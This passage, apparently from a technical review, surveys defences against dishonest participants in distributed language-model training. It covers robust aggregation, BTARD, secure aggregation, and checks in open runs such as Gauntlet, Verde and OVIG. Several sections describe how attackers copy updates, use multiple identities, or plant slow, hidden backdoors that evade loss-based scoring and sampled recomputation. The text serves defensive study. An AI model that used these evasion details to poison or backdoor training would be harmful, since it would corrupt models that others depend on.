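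| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.358 | 2.315 |

Both optimisers lost little performance under these attacks. But every run used the geometric median, so the results compare the optimisers and don't show how much the geometric median helped. Malinovsky and colleagues describe their experiments as checks on simulated workers, not as a guarantee of security in real use. The model they tested also has 38 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models.

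### Why operators may prefer the plain mean

These experiments all trained research models, and none shows that a large production run uses robust aggregation. Operators have several reasons to keep the plain mean.

Robust rules need the individual gradients, while all-reduce is fast because it passes on sums. In the earlier example of 64 workers with gradients of 2 GB each, a server that averages can add each gradient to a running total and then delete it, so it needs little more than 2 GB of memory. To calculate a median, it needs all 64 values for each parameter at the same time, or 128 GB. Several servers can divide this work by taking different parameters. Krum also has to compare 2,016 pairs of gradients, and the servers must add up their parts of each distance before they can select a gradient. Centred clipping is easier to divide, and peers can use it inside a butterfly all-reduce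 without a central server.

Most filtering rules also waste some of the honest workers' computation. If gradients follow a normal distribution, the median of a large group needs about 57% more workers than the mean to reach the same accuracy. Krum uses only one gradient, so with 25 honest workers its random error is roughly five times that of the mean.

For a cluster with one owner, this is a heavy burden at every step to protect against an attack that may never happen. Limiting the length of each gradient stops the crudest attacks with a much smaller burden, and the plain mean was at least as good against several subtle ones. The heavier protection is easier to justify when strangers supply the gradients, since an attack is then likely.

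## How can gradients be combined safely when no server can be trusted?

Peers can combine gradients without a trusted server if they check each other's work. When the training data are public, any peer can recompute another's gradient, so the checks add little traffic. Peers can't do this with private data, and the available methods then require either two servers that do not pool their information or a very large amount of communication.

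### One step of BTARD

BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), a protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues, extends butterfly all-reduce, in which each peer combines one slice of every peer's gradient. Every peer has a public key and signs its messages. Short messages reach the whole group because each peer passes on what it receives to a few neighbours. If a peer signs contradictory messages, such as two different hashes of the same gradient, the signatures are evidence against it, and the other peers ban it.

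With n peers, one training step works as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of examples fixed by a public random seed. It cuts the gradient into n slices and broadcasts a hash of each slice, so it can't change the slices later.
2. Each peer sends slice *j* to peer *j*, which checks the slice against its hash.
3. Peer *j* combines the n slices by centred clipping, which limits each peer's influence. It broadcasts a hash of the result, then sends the result to everyone.
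4. The peers jointly draw a random number, which each of them expands into the same random direction z.
5. Each peer uses z to calculate one check number for every slice and broadcasts it. If peer *j* combined its slice correctly, the check numbers for that slice add up to zero.
6. The same draw picks some peers as validators and assigns each of them another peer. A validator recomputes that peer's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own for the next step.

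The check in step 5 relies on a property of centred clipping. If a peer repeats the clipping until the result x stops changing, then

Σ (g_i − x) · min(1, τ/‖g_i − x‖) = 0

where g_i is the slice from peer *i* and τ is the clipping limit. Each peer knows its own slice and has received x, so it can calculate its own term of this sum. Sending the whole term to everyone would take as much traffic as sending the whole gradient to everyone. The peer therefore broadcasts only the inner product of its term with z, which is a single number.

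Suppose three peers hold the slices (1,2), (4,5) and (7,8), and τ is large enough that nothing is clipped. The correct result is the average, (4,5). The table shows what happens if z is (0.6, 0.8).

| Result that the aggregator returns | Check numbers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5), the correct average | −4.2, 0, 4.2 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | −4.8, −0.6, 3.6 | −1.8 |
| (12, −1) | −4.2, 0, 4.2 | 0 |

The check exposes (5,5) but not (12,−1), although (12,−1) is much further from the truth.

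### Why peers commit before the draw

An aggregator can only find a false result like (12,−1) if it knows z. That result differs from the correct one by (8,−6), which is at right angles to z and so doesn't change the inner product. BTARD therefore makes the aggregator publish a hash of its result before anyone knows z. A false result would then pass only if its error were at right angles to a direction drawn afterwards, which has probability zero in exact arithmetic. Real computers round their results, so a working system has to accept sums very close to zero, and very small errors can therefore pass.

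The validators are also drawn only after the hashes are sent, because a peer that knew in advance that nobody would check it in a certain step could send a false gradient in that step without risk.

The attackers must also be unable to influence the draw. Each peer chooses a random string, hashes it together with its identifier and a second random string that makes the hash impossible to guess, and broadcasts the hash. When all the hashes have arrived, the peers reveal their strings and combine them bitwise. One honest peer's string is enough to make the outcome random. A peer could still force a new draw by refusing to reveal its string when the outcome is unfavorable, so the others ban any peer that refuses and restart without it.

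*VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the output of language models run by strangers, uses a simpler method that hashes all the participants' commitments to produce the random seed. This saves a round of messages, but the last participant to commit can see everyone else's commitments. It could try several versions of its own and publish the one that produces the seed it prefers, unless something else in the system prevents this. Revealing separate random strings prevents this manipulation.

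### Accusations and bans

In the protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues, a validator that finds a wrong gradient accuses the peer that sent it. All the others then recompute the gradient and compare it with the hashes from step 1. They ban the accused if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false, so an attacker can waste the group's time with a false accusation only once per identity.

Accomplices can help a dishonest aggregator by broadcasting false check numbers that bring the sum back to zero. Validators recompute those numbers as well. When they expose one accomplice, the group also bans the aggregator that let the false number pass.

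Some misbehaviour leaves no public evidence, such as withholding data from one peer while sending it to the others. The victim can then demand a ban on the offender, but the group bans the victim too. This can't increase a dishonest minority's share of the group, because each pair of bans removes at least one dishonest peer and at most one honest one. If seven of 16 peers are dishonest, at most six of the remaining 14 will be, so their share falls from 43.8% to at most 42.9%.

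A dishonest validator can approve an accomplice's false gradient, but it can't choose whom to check. If seven of 16 peers are dishonest and there is one validator per step, any given attacker has a 1/16 chance of being drawn for a check, and the validator has a 9/15 chance of being honest. The attacker therefore has a 3.75% chance of being exposed at each step. It would probably get away with a single false gradient, but it has less than a 1% chance of sending them for 150 steps without being exposed.

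These bans limit the total damage. To reach a point where the length of the gradient is at most a, BTARD needs a number of steps that grows as

1/a² + σ²/(n·a⁴) + n²·δ·σ²/(m·a²)

leaving out constants. Here σ measures the random variation among honest gradients, δ is the dishonest share and m is the number of validators. Only the last term depends on the attackers. As a gets smaller, the middle term grows faster than the last, so the attackers' effect becomes negligible in a long and accurate training run. In the corresponding result by Karimireddy and colleagues, for centred clipping on an honest server that bans nobody, the attackers' term is δ·σ²/a⁴ and never becomes negligible.

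### The extra traffic

Each of the n peers broadcasts about n check numbers, so every peer receives on the order of n² extra values. With 64 peers, that is 4,096 values, or about 0.0004% of the 1,000,000,000 in the gradient of a billion-parameter model. The actual count is several times higher because peers also broadcast hashes and other short messages, and relay some of them more than once. The count doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it grows quickly with the number of peers. At about 31,600 peers, n² would equal the length of that gradient.

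On slow connections, waiting can matter more than the volume of data. Gorbunov and colleagues combine the checks so that peers wait for each other only twice per step, and one of these waits occurs while the peers compute their next gradients.

### What BTARD assumes

All peers need access to the training data to recompute gradients. More than half of the peers must be honest, and the proofs assume that the same peers remain dishonest throughout.

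Peers must also be able to reproduce each other's gradients exactly. A change in the last digit of one number produces a completely different hash, so an honest peer whose GPU rounds slightly differently would appear to be cheating. This is a serious obstacle for volunteers with different hardware. The language-model experiments with BTARD don't show how well the method works on mixed hardware, because the 16 machines in the main test all had the same type of GPU.

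The protocol checks only the gradients that peers average. *SENTINEL* protects the values that pipeline stages pass to each other and describes the two protections as complementary. A large model split across volunteers would need both.

### How BTARD performed

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked together at every step until the others had banned them all, usually within 150 steps. With strong clipping (τ = 1), one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which hides false values within normal variation. Recovering from that attack required two validators per step, which used an eighth of the group's computing power.

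Without attacks, the model's final accuracy was 0.6% lower with strong clipping than with ordinary all-reduce. With weaker clipping (τ = 10), it was 0.1% higher, but the model was more vulnerable to very large false gradients. Attackers who sent false gradients only at every tenth step stayed in the training run longer but did less harm at any one time, and one validator was enough with either clipping setting.

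The researchers also tested the median, the geometric median and centred clipping on a trusted server, and all three failed against most of the attacks. The comparison favours BTARD because these rules ban nobody, so the seven attackers could continue to the end of the run. Still, it suggests that finding and removing attackers adds a great deal of protection beyond clipping alone.

The second test trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 cloud machines, again with seven attackers, but with only one validator. The attacks raised the model's error, sometimes considerably, but the model recovered much faster than if training had been restarted. Without attacks, BTARD's final loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary all-reduce. Each training step took about 28.6 seconds. Clipping took less than 3% of that time on a CPU, or less than 4% during an attack, and much less on a GPU.

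A larger run had 64 machines, 31 attackers and four validators. The group banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the model caught up with a normal run after about 150 steps. The researchers tried only the two most effective attacks from the smaller test, once each.

The language-model tests did not include "A Little Is Enough" or the inner-product attack, because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step to coordinate. The attack that required a second validator on CIFAR-10 remains untested on a language model. ALBERT-large is small, with about 18 million parameters. Gorbunov and colleagues chose it because it reuses parameters across many layers, which leaves little data to send.

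### Making newcomers prove honest work

Bans mean little if an attacker can return under a new name, and a majority of honest peers means little if one attacker can register a thousand identities. To resist such Sybil attacks, Gorbunov and colleagues make newcomers work before they count:

1. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else and publishes a signed hash of each one, but the others leave its gradients out of the average. It can't combine slices or act as a validator.
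2. Randomly chosen validators check some of its gradients. After T approvals, the newcomer becomes a full member.
3. It must continue publishing hashes. One missing or false hash leads to a ban.

The group accepts at most half as many newcomers at a time as it has full members, and the rest wait in a queue.

Under this rule, an attacker gains little by dividing its computing power. Suppose it has one GPU and two identities, and computes each identity's gradients only half the time. If T is 10, each identity has a (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, chance of passing all ten checks, and the chance that both pass is about one in a million. On average, the attacker gets about 0.002 full members, compared with one if it uses the whole GPU for a single identity.

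This protection requires honest newcomers to do work that nobody uses. In a group of 64 with four validators per step, a newcomer needs about 160 steps on average to get ten approvals. If 31 members are dishonest, it needs about 310, because the estimate counts only honest validators' checks. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest setting T so that probation lasts long enough for the model to recover from an attack before the attackers can return. In their tests, a probation of 10% of the training time would have been more than three times as long as the longest recovery.

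The rule ties influence to computing power, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can rent more GPUs than all the volunteers own. Even with less than half of the computing power, dishonest peers gain a small advantage because they can approve each other without doing the work and use the time saved to create more identities. A banned attacker can also requalify repeatedly. Gorbunov and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic. Their proofs cover only a fixed group of peers, and no peers joined during their experiments.

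### Replicated parameter servers

Another way to avoid trusting one server is to run several, each with its own copy of the model. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2020) developed such a system in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*.

*Garfield* implements this kind of system. Each server requests gradients from the workers and waits for all but f replies, where f is the largest number of workers that may be dishonest. It can't wait for the rest because a dishonest worker may never reply. It combines the gradients with a robust rule and updates its model. The servers then request each other's models, combine them with a robust rule, and continue training from the result.

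Computer scientists usually protect services against dishonest servers by having every server process the same inputs in the same order and taking a majority vote. This works poorly for training, partly because it would require several workers to process the same batch, according to *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019). On a network with unpredictable delays, honest servers may also receive different gradients first and end up with slightly different models, so a vote that requires identical models would fail. A robust rule can combine models that are close but not identical.

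The method needs many servers. *Asynchronous Fully-Decentralized SGD in the Cluster-Based Model* (2022) describes one such scheme, which needs at least 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f dishonest servers and at least 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f dishonest workers. Tolerating one dishonest server therefore takes at least five servers. The scheme also relies on the unusual assumption that every pattern of communication between honest servers eventually occurs.

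Every server needs every worker's gradient, so traffic grows with the number of servers. In the earlier example of 64 workers with 2 GB gradients, each worker would send 10 GB to five servers and receive 10 GB back, compared with 3.9 GB each way in a ring. Traffic between workers and servers would total 1,280 GB, compared with 256 GB for a single server, and the servers would exchange another 40 GB among themselves.

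El Mhamdi and colleagues measured throughput overheads of 24% to 176% when they assumed a limit on network delays, and 28% to 220% when they didn't. In *Garfield*'s tests, protection against dishonest servers added 53% overhead to a system that already tolerated dishonest workers. Communication caused more than 75% of the total overhead and the robust aggregation rules only 11%, so a faster median would help little. *Garfield* also includes a version without servers, in which every peer sends full vectors to every other peer. This version didn't scale.

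*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) reduces one part of this traffic by having each participant fetch the finished model from any t + 1 aggregators. If at most t aggregators are dishonest, at least one copy comes from an honest one.

Replicated servers don't have to recompute gradients, so the training data can stay with the workers. But in the basic design, each server receives every worker's gradient in readable form. An attacker needs to break into only one server to read the gradients, so using five servers makes training data easier to steal, even though it makes the model harder to corrupt.

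### Inspecting gradients that nobody can read

Robust aggregation rules compare individual gradients, but secure aggregation hides them and reveals only their sum. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) combines the two approaches by using two servers that calculate the distances between gradients without seeing the gradients.

Each worker splits every number in its gradient into two random-looking shares that add up to the number, then sends one share to the model server and the other to the worker server. For example, if one worker splits 4 into 37 and −33, and another splits 7 into −12 and 19, the model server calculates 37 − (−12) = 49 and the worker server calculates −33 − 19 = −52. These results add up to −3, the difference between 4 and 7, but neither server can compute that difference from its own shares.

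A distance also requires squaring the differences, and servers can't multiply shared numbers by multiplying their shares. They use random numbers a, b and c = a·b, prepared in advance and also split into shares. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are. Then

x·y = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)·(y − b)

and each server can calculate its share of the answer. The worker server learns the distance between every two gradients and uses a rule such as Krum to decide which gradients to keep. It passes this decision to the model server in shares. The model server learns only the combined gradient, which is identical to the one the same rule would produce without any secrecy. Sending data takes each worker at most twice as long as usual.

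The scheme assumes that both servers follow the protocol and never pool their shares, since pooling would reveal every gradient. It therefore keeps gradients private from each server, but does not stop the model server from publishing a false result. Hiding the gradients also does not make Krum more robust, so attacks that defeat Krum still work.

*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system that trains intrusion detectors for oilfield networks, lets outsiders check part of the servers' work. Each site publishes a cryptographic commitment to each of its shares. Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the shares, so anyone can confirm that a server has included every accepted contribution. This check doesn't show whether the servers were right to accept or reject a contribution, so it can miss a server that cheats during that decision.

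The extra traffic depends heavily on the rule used to combine gradients. *PRoVeFL* (2026) compares several rules under encryption, with two servers and a 100,000-parameter model. Checking the length of each gradient took 0.005 GB regardless of the number of clients, but this check is also the easiest for subtle attacks to pass. Krum took over 26 GB with 200 clients because it compares all 19,900 pairs of gradients.

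### Why privacy noise helps attackers

Even a correctly computed sum can reveal training data. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding random noise, so that changing one example alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability p. A smaller ε means more privacy. If workers don't trust the server, each has to add noise to its own gradient before sending it.

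This noise makes honest gradients differ more from each other, which gives attackers more room to hide. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, give the standard deviation of the noise for each parameter as

s = 2G · √(2 · ln(1.25/p)) / (b · ε)

where G is the greatest possible length of one example's gradient and b is the number of examples in the batch. With G = 1, b = 1,000, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.00001, s is about 0.019. That seems small, but over a million parameters the noise has a total length of 0.019 × √1,000,000, or about 19, while the gradient's own length is at most 1. Two honest workers would then typically send vectors about 27 apart. A false vector many times longer than the true gradient would look perfectly normal among them.

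A plain average cancels most of the noise when there are many honest workers, but it doesn't cancel the contributions of attackers who all push in the same direction. After averaging, a robust rule can no longer pick those contributions out.

Guerraoui and colleagues prove that the usual guarantees then hold only if the batch size grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of parameters, or the tolerated share of dishonest workers shrinks accordingly. A model with a hundred times as many parameters needs batches ten times as large. Their general result concerns a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for robustness, so training may still succeed without it. Based on their experiments, they nevertheless call the combination impractical.

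In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study how privacy noise affects generalisation error, which measures how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. They prove that adding noise reduces this error when the noise is already strong, even with attackers present, but increases it when the noise is weak. The conflict between privacy and robustness still makes it difficult to fit the training data.

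### Counting votes in secret

Workers would need much less noise if they could add it once, after combining their gradients. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) does this without a server. Its protocol finds an approximate median for each parameter by secretly counting the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions.

Suppose four honest parties hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, a fifth is dishonest, and all values must lie between −4 and 4. To find the median, each party repeatedly answers whether its value is at or below the midpoint of the current range. If at least three of the five answer yes, the median lies in the lower half.

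| Middle of the range | Honest yes answers | Dishonest party's answer | Total | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | no | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 3 | no | 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The dishonest party can change each total by only one, however extreme a value it wants to send.

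Each party codes its answer as 1 for yes or 0 for no, then keeps it secret by splitting it into shares among the members of a small, randomly chosen committee. The committee checks that the hidden number v is 0 or 1 by testing whether v·(1 − v) equals zero, and replaces any other number with 0. It adds up the answers without reading them and passes the total, still in shares, to the next committee in a tree. The top committee adds noise and reveals only the noisy total. The protocol is secure if dishonest parties make up less than a quarter of the whole group and less than a quarter of every committee. When they make up clearly less than a quarter of the group, large enough random committees almost always meet the second condition.

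Touat and colleagues tested the accuracy of this method in unencrypted simulations. In 11 of 12 tests with 11,850 parties, 24% of them dishonest, it was more accurate than two methods in which each party adds its own noise. Under the "Fall of Empires" attack, with ε = 100, it reached 63.1% accuracy on handwritten characters, while the other two reached 16.0% and 10%. These privacy guarantees are weak. Even at ε = 10, which they also tested, the factor e^ε is about 22,000.

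Like the median, the protocol also works less well when parties hold different data. In tests without privacy noise, 25 of 100 parties used the same attack on a CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy was 57% when the honest parties' data were nearly alike, but 21% when their data differed moderately. The attackers in these tests could see all the honest updates, which the real protocol would hide from them.

Communication is a far greater obstacle. If 10% of the parties are dishonest, finding the median of one parameter with ten questions would require the busiest party to send and receive 392 GB in a group of 1,000, or 1.99 TB in a group of a million. Transferring 392 GB takes about 52 minutes at one gigabit per second. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so with a million-parameter model, the busiest party in a group of 1,000 would have to transfer about 392 million GB for each combined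 gradient.

Touat and colleagues calculated these amounts from the size of the messages and didn't run the protocol with a million parties. Because their tree spreads the work, the busiest party handles up to 722 times less traffic than it would with a single committee when 1% of a million parties are dishonest. The protocol still requires far too much communication for training a neural network, though it might suit a group that needs to combine only a few numbers.

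## How is the work of strangers checked in training runs open to the public?

Organisers can test whether a stranger's update improves the model, recompute part of the work, or look for abnormal values. These checks catch most lazy or crude contributors. A slow, targeted manipulation is harder to catch because it barely changes the model's ordinary performance. Recomputation can expose it, but only if it covers the steps in which the manipulation happened.

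### How open runs exchange updates and admit participants

Home and office connections are too slow to carry a full gradient at every step, so in many open runs each participant trains alone for a while and then sends the total change in its parameters, called a pseudo-gradient. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that the Templar project trained this way, with 30 steps between exchanges.

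Participants also compressed what they sent. They cut the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers, sent the 64 largest from each block and carried the rest over to the next round. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. Compared with sending every number in 32 bits, this makes the message smaller by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

A typical round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

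Each participant uploaded its update to its own cloud storage. A validator, a machine that scores the updates, chose which ones to include, and every participant downloaded and averaged those. Because each participant computed the average itself, none could alter a sum before passing it on, as a worker in a ring can. But participants could read each other's updates, which made copying easy, and they had to trust the validator's choice.

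The table compares six runs. The figures for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience come from Lidin and colleagues, who compared their own model with both.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Entry | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines with 112 GPUs | Vetted | Approved list |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | Not given | Vetted | Approved list |
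| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 15 chosen per round | Open | Effect on the loss, use of assigned data, synchronisation |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | At least 70 in total, 16.9 per round on average | Open | The same, and limits on the size of updates |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis) | 7.5 billion | Over 1,700 GPUs | Open, through an authorising server | Integrity of the program code |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Not given | Open | Not given |

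Hardware requirements can limit who is able to join an open run. Each Covenant-72B participant was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which few volunteers own. Node0 split the model into pipeline stages so that each machine held only a few layers, which let participants use consumer GPUs.

Strangers may do only a small share of the work in a run that is open to the public. At one point during the Pluralis-8B run, outside contributors supplied 8% of the computing power and Pluralis supplied the rest.

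Pluralis, a company that develops training over the Internet, used only a weak form of verification in its Node0 run, which checked the integrity of the code, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Protection against false gradients and checks on each stage were still to come. Connections failed so often that some honest machines could average with only 10% of their peers, and their parameters drifted apart. A check that requires identical results from all honest machines would have failed there.

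The fifth project, Gensyn, enters here through Verde, its method for settling disputes about a computation.

### Cheating for payment

Templar pays participants in tokens on the Bittensor blockchain, according to how useful their updates are. Payment attracts a second kind of cheat, who wants to be paid for as little work as possible rather than to harm the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a participant can copy someone else's update and post it before the deadline, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. Snewin adds that a worker might send random gradients because they are easier to produce than real ones.

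Copied updates can be perfectly good, but they still slow training. Suppose 15 updates count equally and one person has supplied five identical ones. The average then contains 11 different updates, one of which has five times the weight of each of the others. If the updates' random errors are independent, the average is only as accurate as an ordinary average of

1 / (10 · (1/15)² + (5/15)²) ≈ 6.4

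updates. The organiser pays for 15 contributions and gets the benefit of about six.

How often participants cheat is unclear. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted an average of 16.9. Lidin and colleagues write that some submissions failed checks or looked copied, but they don't say how many. The organisers also accepted at most 20 updates per round and kept spare participants ready, so the average of 7.5 submissions left out per round is not a measure of cheating.

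### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

Templar's checking system, Gauntlet, measures whether an update helps the model. The validator computes the model's loss on some text, applies the participant's update on its own, and computes the loss again:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ the update, D a random sample of the training data and β a small step size. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.998, the score is 0.002. A harmful update gets a negative score.

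These scores vary widely from round to round, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter run the validators could test only five participants per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested participants against each other and updates a long-term rating for each, much as rating systems for multiplayer games do. In a simulation, a participant who processed twice the usual amount of data soon had a higher rating than one who processed the usual amount, while one who was three rounds behind dropped in the ratings.

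A copied update would also lower the loss, so Gauntlet needs a separate test for copying. Each participant has to train on its own assigned text. The validator scores the update on that text and on random text, and keeps a running average:

μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · sign(score on assigned text − score on random text)

An honest participant's update usually improves the model more on the text it was trained on, so the sign is mostly +1 and μ rises towards 1. A copied update was trained on someone else's text, so it should do about equally well on both samples. Its signs then mostly cancel, and μ stays near 0. Gauntlet multiplies the participant's rating by μ, so a copier's rating ends up close to 0. Someone with two identities might still train a single update on both sets of assigned text and submit it under each identity.

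The payment formula discourages such splitting by subtracting the lowest score from each score and squaring the result. If the lowest score is 0, one participant with a score of 10 earns 100 shares, while ten participants with a score of 1 each earn 10 shares in total. This works only if dividing the hardware lowers each identity's score.

The validator runs faster checks on more participants. It checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own to estimate how many steps apart the two models are, and allows a difference of up to three. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut it to about a third.

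Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour and that a single bad update can do damage before the participant's rating falls. To limit that damage, the 1.2-billion-parameter run rescaled all updates to the same length. Covenant-72B scaled its updates relative to their median length.

A slow, targeted manipulation can exploit the first gap. The random text will almost never contain an attacker's secret trigger, so a participant could train honestly, add a small hidden change and still score well. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted through one pipeline stage hardly changed the validation loss, the quantity Gauntlet measures.

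Rescaling would slow such an attack but not stop it. If one of 17 contributors devoted a tenth of its update's length to the hidden change, the average would move in that direction by 1/170 of an update's length per round. Covenant-72B's batch sizes and total training text imply about 5,500 rounds, over which the change would add up to about 32 update lengths. The other contributors' updates might undo some of it. Neither Templar report tests an attack of this kind.

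### Recomputing the work and settling disputes

If two participants get different results from the same calculation, finding out who is wrong normally means repeating the whole calculation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how a referee with little computing power can settle the dispute by repeating only one operation.

Suppose two trainers each ran the same 8,000 steps and returned different models:

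1. Each trainer sends the referee hashes of 20 saved states, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. The trainers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the hashes first differ and send a hash for each step. The referee now knows the first disputed step.
3. For that step, the trainers send hashes of every operation, such as each matrix multiplication, with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
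4. If the trainers disagree about which operation to run or about its inputs, the referee checks the model's definition or the earlier hashes. If they disagree about the output, the referee repeats that operation.

The trainers rerun 420 steps, about 5% of the job. Each step's hash is derived from the hashes of all its operations, so a trainer can't change its account during the dispute. The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model. It accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, but if all of them cheat in the same way, there is no dispute and the false result stands.

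Verde requires honest trainers to get exactly the same numbers, which normally doesn't happen on different GPUs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs split long sums among many processors, and different GPU models split them differently.

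Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions within each sum but still computes separate sums in parallel. This slows the GPU down, as the table shows.

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B with LoRA | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

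With two trainers and the 67% overhead, training Llama-1B takes about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof of correct training would still take far more computation, which Arun and colleagues estimate at no less than 10,000 times the work of the training itself.

The tested version of RepOps works only on a single GPU and only with 32-bit numbers. Covenant-72B's participants each used at least eight GPUs, so Verde couldn't have checked their work without further development, including a way to make all-reduce add numbers in a fixed order. Templar also allows participants to change their settings or process extra data if that improves their updates, so there is no single correct result to reproduce.

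Where Verde can be used, it is well suited to catching slow manipulation, because even a tiny change to one parameter produces a different hash. It wouldn't detect poisoned examples in the agreed training data, because honest trainers would compute the same result from them.

### Allowing for honest numerical differences

A verifier can also accept small differences and reject larger ones. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for customers who pay one outside provider to adapt a model. The same check could in principle be used on a volunteer's work, if the volunteer's data and settings are fixed in advance.

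The customer first has the same training steps run honestly on several kinds of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. The check then works as follows:

1. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. It publishes a hash that commits it to all these states.
2. A random draw selects some of the intervals.
3. Members of a committee repeat each selected interval from its saved starting state. They then compute a gradient from their own end state and another from the provider's, using the same examples.
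4. They sort the differences between the two gradients by size and compare them with the recorded limits at many points, such as the median and the 90th percentile. If any limit is exceeded, the interval fails.

Comparing many points prevents a provider from hiding a large change to a few parameters behind a small average difference.

Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts on two text models, an image classifier and an image generator. The provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed with less precision than promised, or altered some of the input. OVIG detected every case. When the committee checked every step, the differences were typically between about 700 and 2.4 million times the limit.

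False alarms were rare. With limits taken from the first 100 steps, at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps failed. For the attack tests, Su and colleagues tripled the limits, and no honest interval failed. The highest failure rate, 1.1% of honest intervals, occurred when they applied tripled limits from a mathematics dataset to general instructions.

A low rate per interval can still be costly, because one failure is enough to lose the provider its payment and part of its deposit. If the committee opens 25 intervals and each has an independent 1.1% chance of a false alarm, an honest provider has a

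1 − 0.989²⁵ ≈ 24%

chance of failing. Customers therefore need to set new limits when the data change substantially.

Su and colleagues also tested a targeted attack by a provider that knows the limits. At each step, the provider adds as much as it can of a second gradient that pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers. They used 100 examples where the model was already close to changing its answer. Without a check, 100 steps changed 86% of the chosen answers of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. With OVIG's limits, the attack changed none, and the typical push was about 71,000 times too weak to change an answer. If such pushes added up, the attacker would need about seven million steps. A similar attack on an image classifier changed all ten chosen answers while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed it.

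This is the best evidence in the four studies that a check can stop a slow, targeted attack, but it applies only to intervals that the committee opens. In the setting that Su and colleagues recommend, which adds 14.3% to the computing work, a run of one million steps has 500 intervals and the committee opens 5% of them. An attacker would therefore do better to make one large change than many small ones. Ersoy and colleagues inserted their backdoor in ten additions over 250 steps, which could fit inside one 2,000-step interval, and the committee would have only a 5% chance of opening that interval.

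Su and colleagues use a deposit to deter such gambles, and calculate that about $493 is enough in their example. That may discourage a provider that wants to save on electricity, but it would do little to stop someone who values a hidden backdoor at thousands of dollars. The deposit or the share of opened intervals would therefore have to rise with the value of the model. The check also depends on most committee members being honest, and gives them access to the training data.

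### Checking what passes between pipeline stages

When strangers each hold only some of the model's layers, they exchange more than parameter gradients. During the forward pass, each stage sends the next stage its activations, the intermediate values it computes from the text. During the backward pass, each stage sends the previous stage activation gradients, which show how the error would change if those values changed. A false value at one stage affects the calculations of the others.

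Robust aggregation doesn't solve this problem because the next stage needs the activations for a particular piece of text, and averaging them with activations for other text would destroy that information. Having a second worker repeat every calculation would work, but *SENTINEL*, a paper by researchers at Pluralis, estimates that this halves the speed of training.

SENTINEL instead places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of all the workers' values, calculated like worker momentum, with β = 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for their gradients. It measures how far each worker's values are from this average in four ways: the mean absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and the difference in distribution.

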